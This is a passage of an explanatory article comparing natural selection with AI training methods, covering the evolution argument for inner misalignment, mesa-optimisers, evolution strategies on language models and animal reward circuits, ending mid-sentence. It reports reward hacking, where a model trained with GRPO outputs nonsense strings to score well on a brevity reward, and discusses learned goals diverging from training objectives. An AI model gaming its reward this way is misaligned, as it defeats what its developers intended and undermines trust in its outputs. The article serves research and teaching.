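# Evolution, Reward Circuits and AI Training: What the Comparison Shows About Learned Goals

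## What is being compared when AI training is likened to evolution?

AI safety researchers often compare the training of an AI system to the evolution of the human brain. Both are long automatic processes that produce something able to act in the world, which may or may not aim at what the process selected for. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet people want food, sex, company and status, and many don't want children. Some researchers see this as a warning about AI. Others accept these facts about people but compare AI training to what one brain learns in a lifetime from its evolved reward circuits. Much of the dispute is about which terms in biology correspond to which terms in machine learning.

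### Selection, gradient descent and reward

Natural selection is the change in a population's inherited traits that happens when some variants leave more descendants than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, uses the human taste for sugar as an example. Ancestors who liked sugar ate apples and reproduced, and over many generations the gene variant behind the taste spread through the whole population.

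Biologists measure success in this process by inclusive fitness, an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives who share those genes. A woman who helps her sister raise two extra children spreads her own genes about as much, on average, as if she had raised one extra child herself. Only the gene variants that differ within a species count toward this sharing. A sister counts as one-half related because she has a 50% chance of carrying any given variant. Chimpanzees have 95% of a person's genes, as Yudkowsky (2007) remarks in *Thou Art Godshatter*, but that resemblance doesn't count toward inclusive fitness.

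On the machine side the basic method is gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and gradient descent repeatedly changes every parameter a little in the direction that most reduces a measured error, the loss. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, pictures someone searching for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark with only a ball to help: let the ball roll a little, stop it, let it roll again. If $J$ is the loss and $\theta_i$ is one of the parameters, each step makes the change

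$$\theta_i \to \theta_i - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $\epsilon$, the learning rate, is a small positive number. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the loss goes down at every step until the slope is nearly flat. The ball may come to rest in a nearby hollow and never reach the lowest valley.

A network that sorts photographs of dogs and cats, for example, takes the 30,000 colour values of a 100-by-100-pixel picture and outputs a number. Each step of gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters slightly to bring that number closer to 0 for dogs and 1 for cats. A low loss doesn't establish what the network has learned. Hanada points out that if several of the dog pictures show huskies in the snow, one of the low points in the loss landscape may correspond to the rule that snow means dog.

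Many tasks don't come with right answers the way labeled photographs do. For those tasks, engineers use reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they are followed by higher reward. A program learning Pac-Man, for example, tries out moves, and the moves that led to more points become more frequent. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens to a learner into the number or signal that drives its learning. For an agent in a maze, the rule might give 1 if the agent reached a door and 0 otherwise. In modern systems, reinforcement learning usually uses gradient descent to change the parameters, and the reward determines the direction of the changes.

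### How developers train a current language model

Language models are trained in several stages, which Hanada's lecture notes cover in the usual order. The first is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text. At each position in an enormous quantity of writing, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it was one in a hundred, about 4.6. There is no reward at this stage, and the network's predictions have no effect on what it reads next. Developers then usually continue training on a much smaller set of texts in which someone gives an instruction and gets a good answer.

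Reinforcement learning comes next, with rewards from two main sources. One is judgements by people or other AI systems about which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. The reward model then scores new answers from the language model, far more than any group of people could read, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

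The other source is tasks that a computer can check. The model works on a mathematics problem with a known solution, or writes a program that has to pass a set of tests, and a short piece of code compares the result with the requirement and assigns a reward. The individual score doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but the code checks only what its writer thought to include.

In the comparison with evolution, a language model has no single training criterion. At different times, its developers have selected for matching human text, scoring well with a judge (or a model of a judge), and passing tests.

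### The evolution argument and where it came from

Put as numbered steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms by one criterion, the spread of their genes.
2. Humans came out of that process, and humans do not aim at spreading their genes.
3. So a process that selects by one criterion can produce a mind that aims at something else.
4. AI training is a process of the relevant kind.
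5. So a trained system may not aim at what its training selected for.

Alignment researchers call the outcome in step 5 inner misalignment, meaning a mismatch between the criterion a system was trained on and the goal it pursues.

Step 2 is about what people aim at. How well they serve their genes is a separate, empirical question. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the claim in a form that is hard to deny: people regularly trade inclusive fitness off against other things they value. Someone can accept this and still reject a more contested claim about AI, which the post treats separately, that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

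The first three steps predate the worry about neural networks. Yudkowsky set them out in two short essays, dated 11 and 13 November in the GreaterWrong archive (2007). One of them, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, takes its title from a line by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A taste bud, Yudkowsky writes, is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. It helps people get food only indirectly, by making them want more food like what they just ate. When people were often close to starving, that was enough to make them eat what they needed. In a country full of cheap chocolate, the same taste bud can lead someone to want chocolate, eat too much of it, get fat, go on fewer dates and have fewer children. Selection has had too little time to respond, so the taste bud hasn't changed.

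Two days later, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, he took up the obvious follow-up question. Why didn't evolution build a creature that simply wants to spread its genes, and eats because it knows that food leads to offspring? Yudkowsky grants that such a creature is possible in principle. His explanation for its absence is historical:

- Brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any brain could reason about distant consequences. No early animal could work out that sugary food in autumn becomes fat, which gets it through the winter, so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer.
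- Selection therefore worked through signals close at hand. An apple tastes good, and the brain only has to find out how to get more apples.
- When human ancestors did begin to reason about consequences, they reasoned about how to get the things that already felt rewarding. That was a small addition to an existing brain, whereas a mind that wanted only inclusive fitness would have needed a rebuild from scratch.
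- Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century anyway.

Neither essay mentions AI training. Twelve years later, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known technical statement of the step from there to machine learning, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition deliberately excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does none of the searching that its designer did. It also generally excludes image classifiers, although the gradient descent that produces them is an optimiser. But a network might come to run a search of its own, and then there are two optimisers, each with its own objective. Hubinger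 and colleagues call the one that shapes the network the base optimiser and the one the network runs the mesa-optimiser (*mesa* being Greek for "below").

They write the relation between the two as a pair of equations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi$ for a policy, a way of acting. The left-hand equation describes training, which picks the parameters whose behaviour does best by the training objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. The right-hand equation rests on the assumption that the network acts as well as possible by its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. $O_{\text{mesa}}$ does not appear in the left-hand equation. Training responds to what the network does, so any inner objective that leads to the same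 behaviour in training does equally well.

In their toy case, an agent in a maze gets a reward for reaching a door. Suppose every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things then collect the same reward, and nobody can tell them apart until someone puts them in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the same split. Selection is the outer optimiser, and its objective is inclusive fitness. In their view, plants only follow rules of thumb that selection has already settled, whereas a human brain searches and plans for its own objectives, so a person can decide to have no children. They suggest that people pursue food, resources, community and mating in place of reproduction because these proxies went along with it in ancestral conditions. Proxies also take less thought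 to pursue. A child who dislikes pain will try not to stub its toe, but one who cared only about spreading its genes would first have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

This illustration was not meant to prove much. A footnote calls it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and says it is not expected to survive close scrutiny. The rest of the paper argues from features of machine learning. If the existence proof holds, it supports the "may" in step 5, but only for systems that turn out to pursue goals.

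By 2025 the claim had become stronger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares title their chapter on the subject "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay critical of the book, the comparison with natural selection is the book's main argument against alignment methods that rely on gradient descent: evolution optimised people purely for reproduction, yet people happily use condoms, so there is no reason to expect the training of language models to go any better. The chapter also covers how gradient descent differs from natural selection and what the difference implies for what AIs will want, according to the book's web page *Resources for Chapter 4*. Still, the chapter's title states a general rule where Hubinger and colleagues had offered a possibility, and a single example from biology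 can't establish a general rule unless step 4 is very well supported.

### Three ways of matching the parts

According to Step 4, AI training is a process "of the relevant kind". The table lists three ways to interpret that phrase.

| In biology | (a) Evolution is the training run | (b) The genome is the code | (c) Evolution is the research field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training run | No counterpart: engineers write the code | Researchers, who revise designs and reward functions between runs |
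| The genome | The parameters that training sets | The code for training and running the model | The code and reward function with which a run begins |
| One lifetime | Use of the finished model | The training run | One training run |
| An adult human | The trained model | The trained model | The trained model |

Matching (a) appears in Hubinger and colleagues and in the numbered argument above. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes says this matching requires three things (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities like a person's). First, an outer algorithm must find an inner one. Second, the outer algorithm must do most of the design work, so people see the result without knowing how it works. Third, the inner algorithm must be the intelligent system by itself and answer questions without the outer one, just as a person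 can answer a hard question without further evolution.

Byrnes prefers matching (b). In his version, the human genome corresponds to the code repository for training and running a Pac-Man agent, learning within a lifetime corresponds to the agent's training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained agent. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution, so Byrnes calls this "intelligent design, not evolution."

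Matching (c) roughly keeps the lower three rows of Byrnes's scheme but gives evolution a counterpart. Engineers seldom get a reward function right the first time, and Byrnes expects them to start with whatever is easy and obvious and continue by trial and error. Over many training runs, the field as a whole keeps the designs that work and changes those that don't. Like evolution, this is a slow outer process that shapes a faster learner, except that engineers can look ahead.

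There is disagreement about which matching is right, and the choice changes what the human case is evidence of. Under (a), a couple who use contraception are like trained models that have departed from the training criterion, which was inclusive fitness. Under (b), the criterion was the reward their own brains produced, and sex with contraception still produces it. The question is then whether people end up aiming at that reward.

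### What "learned reward system" can mean

Writers can use "learned reward system" to mean quite different things in a brain or a training run, which causes further confusion.

An animal's reward circuitry is the set of brain systems, partly fixed by the genome, that produce and carry the signals from which the animal learns what to seek and avoid. Popular accounts often loosely call these systems limbic. If the circuitry was "learned" at all, the species learned it through selection over many generations, so a baby doesn't have to find out that sugar is pleasant.

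The animal does learn for itself where the rewards are. In Yudkowsky's example, the genes supply a reward for eating fatty food, and the animal discovers which prey tastes best. In reinforcement learning, a learned estimate of the future reward that follows from a situation or plan is called a value function. An animal's estimates change with its experience and are lost when it dies. Byrnes divides the brain in roughly the same way. One subsystem, in the neocortex, learns a model of the world and plans towards high reward, and another calculates the reward, among many other things.

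The reward model used to train a language model is a third case. Like the reward circuitry, it sits outside the learner and scores its outputs during training. Unlike the circuitry, it is fitted by developers, who use gradient descent on recorded judgements, and it can be wrong about how the judges would have rated a new answer. The reward for a mathematics problem with a known solution is not learned in any of these senses, because a programmer writes it directly.

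## How alike are natural selection and gradient descent as search processes?

The evolution argument depends on AI training being a process "of the relevant kind". The most obvious reason to think so is that natural selection and gradient descent both repeatedly make small local improvements, with no plan for where they will end up. Biologists have an update rule for natural selection, so how similar the two processes are is partly a mathematical question.

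### Two update rules

Written for all parameters at once, a step of gradient descent is $\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,\nabla J(\theta)$, where $\nabla J$ lists the slope of the loss for every parameter. The counterpart in biology is an equation that Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here $\bar{z}$ lists the average values of some traits in a population, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in those averages over one generation. The selection gradient $\beta$ measures how strongly fitness depends on each trait while the others stay the same. *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) defines $\beta$ through a regression of relative fitness on the traits. For a single trait, *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* gives $\beta$ as the derivative of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to the trait's mean.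 This version makes the link to machine learning plain, because it shows that $\beta$ is a slope, like $\nabla J$, though selection moves up the slope rather than down it.

Plain gradient descent has no counterpart to the matrix $G$. The diagonal entries of $G$ are the heritable variances of the traits, and its other entries are the covariances, which measure how much the heritable parts of two traits vary together.

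Suppose that deer with longer legs leave more fawns and that heavier deer leave fewer, so that the selection gradient is 1 for leg length and −0.5 for weight. Suppose also that genes for long legs tend to make a deer heavy. With variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, the change in one generation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\ 0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

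The deer get heavier even though selection acts against weight, because the deer with the longest legs have the most fawns and are mostly heavy. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a paper on the plant *Brassica rapa*, splits this kind of response into a direct part, from a trait's own variance, and an indirect part, from its covariances with other traits. For the deer's weight, the direct part is −0.5 and the indirect part is +0.8, which gives a net change of +0.3.

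Mean fitness still rises in this example, as it always does to a first approximation under Lande's equation, because a covariance matrix can't turn a step downhill. But it can turn the step far from the direction in which fitness climbs fastest. Here, the step (0.6, 0.3) is 53 degrees away from that direction, (1, −0.5). *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, treats this deflection as a measure of how much the available genes constrain adaptation.

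*Direct From Darwin* (2026), which derives training algorithms from evolutionary theory, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". In machine learning terms, $G$ is a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales and turns the gradient before the step. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, also uses a preconditioner, which scales each parameter's step based on a running record of its past gradients. But nobody chooses $G$, which reflects whatever heritable variation the population happens to have. Where there is none, selection produces no response, however steep the slope.

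Networks also show something like the deer's weight gain, even with no preconditioner. Let $z$ now list some behaviours of a network, let $A$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and let $b$ be the direction in which changes of behaviour would lower the loss fastest. A step of gradient descent changes the parameters by $\epsilon A^{T}b$, and the behaviours therefore change by about

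$$\Delta z \approx \epsilon\,AA^{T}b$$

This is Lande's equation with $\epsilon AA^{T}$ in place of $G$. When two behaviours rely on the same parameters, their shared entry in $AA^{T}$ is large, and training that strengthens one can also strengthen the other, even when strengthening the other slightly raises the loss. In both evolution and training, this movement in the wrong direction is usually temporary. If the correlation is imperfect and the best combination of traits stays fixed, later steps move the second trait back toward its best value.

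Lande's equation also has conditions. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, it comes from a theory of infinite sexual populations in which very many genes each have a tiny effect, and real traits sometimes evolve in the opposite direction to its prediction because they are correlated with unmeasured traits. The equation describes one generation of breeding well when its conditions are met, but it doesn't describe the history of life.

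### Getting a gradient out of random changes

No deer calculates a derivative, so it may seem odd that the population's average moves along one. Evolution strategies, a family of computer algorithms from the 1970s, make the trick easy to follow. Take a network with parameters $\theta$ and make $N$ copies, adding to each a list of random numbers $u$, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 and multiplied by a small number $\sigma$. Give every copy the task and record its reward $R$. Then average the random lists, weighting each by the reward its copy received:

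$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{\sigma N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(\theta+\sigma u_n)\,u_n$$

When $\sigma$ is small, the reward of a copy is about $R(\theta)+\sigma\,(g\cdot u)$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Multiplying this by $u$ and averaging over all possible random lists removes the $R(\theta)$ term, because $u$ is as often positive as negative. The random numbers for different parameters are independent, so the cross-terms in the other term also average to zero, leaving only $\sigma g$. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives $g$, so random changes and a score recover the gradient on average.

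With a finite number of copies the cross-terms don't cancel exactly, and there are a lot of them. Each parameter's estimate is contaminated by the effects of all the other random changes in the same copy. For a network with $d$ parameters, and with the constant $R(\theta)$ already subtracted, the squared error of the whole estimate is about

$$\frac{d+1}{N}\,|g|^2$$

With 30 copies of a billion-parameter network, the squared noise is about 33 million times the squared signal, and the estimated gradient is almost at right angles to the true one. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training, finds all billion slopes without this error for a given batch of data. It does so in one backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

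### When mutate-and-select matches gradient descent

Evolution strategies average over all their copies, whereas selection keeps some variants and discards others. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a very simple form of selection that uses a single network. At each step, the computer adds an independent random number, with variance $\sigma^2$, to every parameter. If the loss doesn't go up, the computer keeps the mutation. If the loss goes up by $\Delta J$, it keeps the mutation with probability $e^{-k\Delta J}$, where $k$ sets how strict the selection is.

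In the limit of very small mutations, they proved, the parameters follow

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=-\frac{k\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}+\text{random noise}$$

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of $k\sigma^2/2$ and noise on top. If selection is perfectly strict and never accepts a worse network, the average movement still follows the slope, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture. It does require the loss to be a fixed function of the parameters.

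They then checked the result on networks learning to reproduce a sine curve. One had 90 parameters and another had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. Individual runs of mutation and selection fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and averaging 100 runs of the larger network gave nearly the same value for each parameter as gradient descent did. In a test with looser selection, single runs looked little like gradient descent, and only their average matched it. With larger mutations, the procedure learns differently from gradient descent, and with still larger ones it fails to learn in any reasonable time.

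The theorem concerns the direction of the search, but selection also makes much less progress per step than gradient descent. Under strict selection, the formula of Whitelam and colleagues implies that an attempted mutation lowers the loss by $\sigma|\nabla J|/\sqrt{2\pi}$ on average. A gradient step as long as a typical mutation would lower it by $\sqrt{2\pi d}$ times as much, where $d$ is the number of parameters. This factor is about 217 for the 7,489-parameter network and about 79,000 for a network with a billion parameters.

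*GO-EA in the light of SGD* (2023) reports a second equivalence, for algorithms based on a biological model of adaptation by successive mutations, and includes a demonstration on handwritten digits. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual form of gradient descent and estimates the slope from a random batch of examples at each step.

Oly Sourbut published a similar proof on the forum LessWrong, written with AI safety in mind. In his model, a parent produces one perfect copy and one mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to continue the lineage. He assumed a fixed fitness function, a genome made of continuous numbers, tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction, a population of one or two, and no exchange of genes. Under these assumptions, the expected step points exactly along the fitness gradient. He admitted that none of them is fully true of nature, and he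 sketched a second model with a large population whose genes mix freely.

A critic on the forum accepted that both processes search locally and involve randomness but objected to the word "equivalent":

- The noise is of a different type. In SGD it comes from sampling the data, so two parameters that always respond to the same feature of the examples move up and down together. In Sourbut's model their random movements are independent.
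- The length of the step depends on the slope in a way that it doesn't in SGD.
- The result was more or less guaranteed. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, the gradient is the only thing left that could single out a direction, and nearly any local search would pass the test.

Sourbut conceded that he hadn't matched the noise. He considered step length minor, since engineers change it all the time and no one thinks this changes the nature of training.

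The critic's third point seems right, and it also applies to attempts to derive both processes from the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of anything changes in a population. *Direct From Darwin* itself describes that equation as foundational but tautological. A framework that covers every process of differential change will cover these two. Still, Sourbut's modest conclusion holds. Under stated conditions, selection moves a population uphill on average, and this is more than a figure of speech. Whether the differences in detail matter depends on what someone wants to infer from the similarity.

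### Where the likeness breaks down

Gradient descent and natural selection assign credit differently. Backpropagation traces an error back through the network and computes a separate correction for each parameter. Selection depends only on how whole organisms fare, so an excellent new gene is lost if the deer carrying it has a bad heart and dies before breeding.

An example that circulates among alignment researchers shows how much this can matter. Imagine a network with two identical components and a check that turns the output into rubbish unless the two agree. A random mutation to one component ruins the network, and the chance that both mutate in the same way is negligible, so mutation and selection leave the pair alone. Gradient descent can change both at once, because the slope along the line where they agree is as available to it as any other. (In practice it might move very slowly.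 If that line curves, a step of ordinary size falls off it.)

Mutations are discrete, since each letter of DNA is one of four and can't change by a thousandth. When hundreds of genes contribute to a trait, the population's average can still shift smoothly, which is why Lande's equation works as well as it does. But mutations can also delete or duplicate genes, which changes the number of parameters evolution is searching over, and a big mutation can cross a dip in fitness that small steps could not, whereas ordinary training keeps the architecture fixed and follows the local slope.

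Sexual reproduction shuffles the genes of two parents, so a gene appears in many different bodies, and its spread depends more on its average effect than on the other genes it first appeared with. This recombination partly corrects natural selection's crude credit assignment, and gradient descent has no equivalent.

Whether natural selection increases organisms' fitness depends partly on whether inheritance is fair. Normally, each of a parent's two versions of a gene has a 50% chance of getting into any one egg or sperm, but some genes beat those odds. Male mice with one copy of a gene cluster called the t-haplotype make a sort of poison that disables sperm lacking the cluster, which spreads even though it harms the mice. So natural selection doesn't reliably increase organisms' fitness, even on average. In gradient descent, by contrast, every parameter's change comes from the same loss.

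In a finite population, chance also changes the frequency of genes, a process called genetic drift. By a standard result in population genetics, a new variant that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, because most new variants disappear by accident while they are still rare. In small populations, chance outweighs weak selection. SGD also has random noise, from the choice of examples, but a weak slope obscured by noise in one batch is still there in the next, whereas a lost variant has to arise again.

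**Changing selection pressures.** The proofs above assume a fixed landscape, but in nature the landscape changes, partly because other organisms and the population itself evolve. When females are scarce, for example, parents who have daughters do well until daughters become common enough to remove the advantage. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* notes, in a list of parallels between the two processes, that antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones where there are no antibiotics. Text prediction has a much steadier criterion, and developers choose the text. The closest equivalent in AI to evolution's changing landscape is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

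### How much information a step brings

*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) suggests thinking of natural selection as an algorithm for accumulating information. This gives a rough way to compare it with training, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

The physicist David MacKay worked out how fast selection can collect bits in a chapter of his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model a genome has $L$ genes, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. How fast it improves depends on where the variation comes from:

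- Without sex, all variation comes from mutation. Once most genes are good, most mutations do harm, so a high mutation rate costs more than selection can win back. At the best compromise the population gains about one bit per generation at most, however long the genome is.
- With sex, the gain can be of the order of $\sqrt{L}$ bits per generation. Take 10,000 genes, half of them good on average and well mixed. Shuffling alone makes the number of good genes vary between individuals with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half of the population averages about 40 more good genes than the whole. The survivors' children keep that gain, and shuffling spreads them out again for the next round.

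A population that reproduces without sex misses most of the information it could gain from selection through deaths. Two good mutations that arise in different lines compete, and one is eventually lost, whereas sex can bring both into the same descendant. Bounds on how much information selection can provide are generous because they assume that the effects of genes simply add up, which real genes' effects don't.

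In text prediction, a loss of about 0.7 equals one bit. An average loss of 2 per token is therefore about 2.9 bits, so a batch of a million tokens contains about 2.9 million bits that the network failed to predict. This figure is also an upper limit on what one gradient step can learn from the batch. Much of it is unpredictable detail, such as which surname a novelist picked, and the step captures only a little of the rest.

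A reward at the end of an episode carries far less information. Suppose a model writes several thousand tokens of reasoning and a program marks the final answer right or wrong. The mark carries at most one bit, so a thousand episodes provide at most a thousand bits. It reaches that maximum only if the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the mark carries 0.08 bits on average.

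These numbers count different things, good genes in one case and surprising tokens in the other, so only their orders of magnitude are worth comparing. Those are far apart, and on this measure reinforcement learning with a single final reward is much closer to selection than text prediction is. Reinforcement learning also resembles selection in that the model produces varied attempts, each attempt receives one overall score, and nobody shows the model what a better attempt would have looked like. One common method, GRPO, gives the model the same question several times and rewards each answer for how far it beats the group's average, which is much like relative fitness.

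The comparison fails at the next stage. In its simplest form, the reinforcement-learning update for an answer $y$ is

$$\Delta\theta=\epsilon\,(R-\bar{R})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward and $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. The reward is a single number, but the last factor is an exact gradient from backpropagation. Training can't tell which sentence of the answer earned the reward. It does have the exact effect of every parameter on making that answer more likely, and selection has nothing of the sort. So reinforcement learning gets its information roughly the way selection does and uses it the way text prediction does. It also usually starts from a network that pretraining has already filled with information from text.

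### Evolution strategies on language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to language models with between half a billion and eight billion parameters. Until recently, most researchers assumed that the method would not work for large networks, because of the noise that the formula describes. Each round used just 30 perturbed copies of the model. Every copy chose its words without randomness, so differences in reward came only from the changed parameters. The original model's parameters then moved towards the perturbations that had scored above average.

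The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The comparison was with GRPO and with PPO, the other standard reinforcement-learning method for language models. Qiu and colleagues gave all the methods the same number of scored attempts and measured the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | Evolution strategies |
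|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Over all seven models they tested, evolution strategies gained 36.4 percentage points on average, against 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that 30 random perturbations carry almost no usable signal about billions of parameters. Qiu and colleagues don't claim to have an explanation, but they suggest that fine-tuning a pretrained model may involve only a small number of directions. The noise formula counts errors in every direction, but an error in a direction that doesn't affect the model's answers is harmless. If that's right, the result depends heavily on pretraining, which used gradient descent, and it gives no reason to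 think that evolution strategies could have produced the model from scratch.

A second experiment, closer to the question of goals, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give brief answers. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, regardless of whether the answer was right. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. This is reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented it. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without this penalty and produced no nonsense in any of the reported runs.

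The proposed explanation is that GRPO improves one set of parameters, while evolution strategies improve the average reward of many slightly different networks. An exploit that works for one network but fails for similar ones scores badly on average. A second proposed reason is that GRPO draws each token at random, which gives it many chances to find an exploit. Biologists call a version of the first effect "survival of the flattest". When mutation is frequent, a variant whose mutant offspring also do well can beat a fitter variant whose mutant offspring do badly.

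This narrow result comes from a single model with a very crude reward and four runs per setting, and Qiu and colleagues say that they still lack direct evidence for the mechanism. Averaging would not protect against an exploit that works equally well across the whole cloud. Natural selection doesn't reliably prevent exploits either, as the mice with the t-haplotype demonstrate. But the experiment does show that two searches can start from the same network, use the same reward and arrive at different behaviour, which is evidence against treating all uphill searches as interchangeable.

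### From similar searches to similar goals

Part of the warning about AI holds without a proof that natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent. Selection, evolution strategies and gradient descent all depend on how a system performs while it's being scored, so none of them can distinguish the agent that seeks doors from the agent that seeks red things. The same would be true of a search that generated whole networks at random and kept the best. *Optimisation*, a forum essay on the difference between selecting and predicting, makes the general claim that things that emerge from selection "needn't intend" the outcomes they reliably reach. The essay counts gradient descent on Atari games as selection. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates to reject, which is true, but the claim about intentions doesn't depend on one.

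This reasoning shows only that learned goals needn't match the training objective. Predicting which goals are likely requires knowing which of the many equally good solutions a search tends to find, and that depends on details the proofs leave out. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* broadly supports the comparison, yet it lists the parallel between brains and optimisers inside neural networks among those that "feel more tenuous".

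Whitelam and colleagues conclude from their theorem that, where the correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same networks, which behave the same way on new inputs. But this applies only when both methods use the same architecture, loss and starting point, and evolution and AI developers share none of these. Selection changes genomes, and a genome has far too little room to specify what an adult knows. It builds a brain that then learns for itself. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the parameters that produce a language model's answers.

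Suppose natural selection were replaced by a process that could compute exact gradients of inclusive fitness for an early primate's genes. It would increase fitness faster than natural selection did, but it would still be adjusting genes, and those genes would still have to act through a brain that learns from things like the taste of fruit. It could easily produce an animal with a sweet tooth. Qiu and colleagues made roughly the reverse swap, using evolutionary search instead of gradient descent to train a language model, and the result was a model that gives short answers. If human goals diverged from inclusive fitness because genes had to work through a learning brain, then mutation and selection as such had little to do with the divergence, and the part of biology to examine is the reward circuitry that the genes built.

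## How do an animal's reward circuits shape what it learns to do?

An animal's reward circuits measure what its body lacks, respond to things that would help, and change its brain so that the animal gets more of those things. For example, a thirsty monkey learns to reach for a lever when a light comes on because it then gets a drop of juice.

### From thirst to a reward signal

When the monkey goes without water, its blood gets saltier. This triggers a response from neurons in and next to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate thirst, hunger and temperature. When juice touches the monkey's tongue, taste cells send signals to the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. The monkey is born with both of these systems.

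The hypothalamus and brainstem connect to a small group of midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Their long branches spread into the frontal cortex and through the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reports that many of the branches in the striatum end on the same tiny spines that receive signals from the cortex. Those signals carry information about the light and the lever, so dopamine arrives where it can strengthen or weaken the link between seeing the light and reaching.

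No sensory cell detects reward itself. Animals must learn that the sight of an apple signals reward, but they don't have to learn to like sweetness, since mice that have never had sugar lick it up eagerly the first time they taste it. *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* (2011), a textbook chapter on brain evolution, therefore overgeneralizes when it concludes from the lack of reward-detecting cells that animals must learn what rewards look, smell and taste like.

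These circuits are loosely called the "limbic system". "Limbic" comes from the Latin for "border" and originally referred to a ring of cortex around the brainstem. Anatomists disagree about what else belongs to the system. Most lists include the hippocampus, which is better known for memory and navigation, and many leave out the dopamine neurons and most of the striatum. The name is also associated with Paul MacLean's "triune brain" theory, in which an emotional mammalian brain sits on top of a reptilian brain, with a rational brain above both. *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* rejects this theory. Counterparts of the striatum and of many limbic structures appeared at about the same time, in early vertebrates, so evolution did not add a separate emotional layer later. "Reward circuitry" is a better name because it describes what the parts do.

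### Learning from the next prediction

The juice arrives a second or more after the light, and a wrong turn in a maze may come many steps before the dead end. The brain has to connect the outcome with the earlier event that mattered. Temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s partly from data on animals, does this by using each prediction to help correct the one before it.

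The value function $V$, which estimates future reward, counts later rewards for less:

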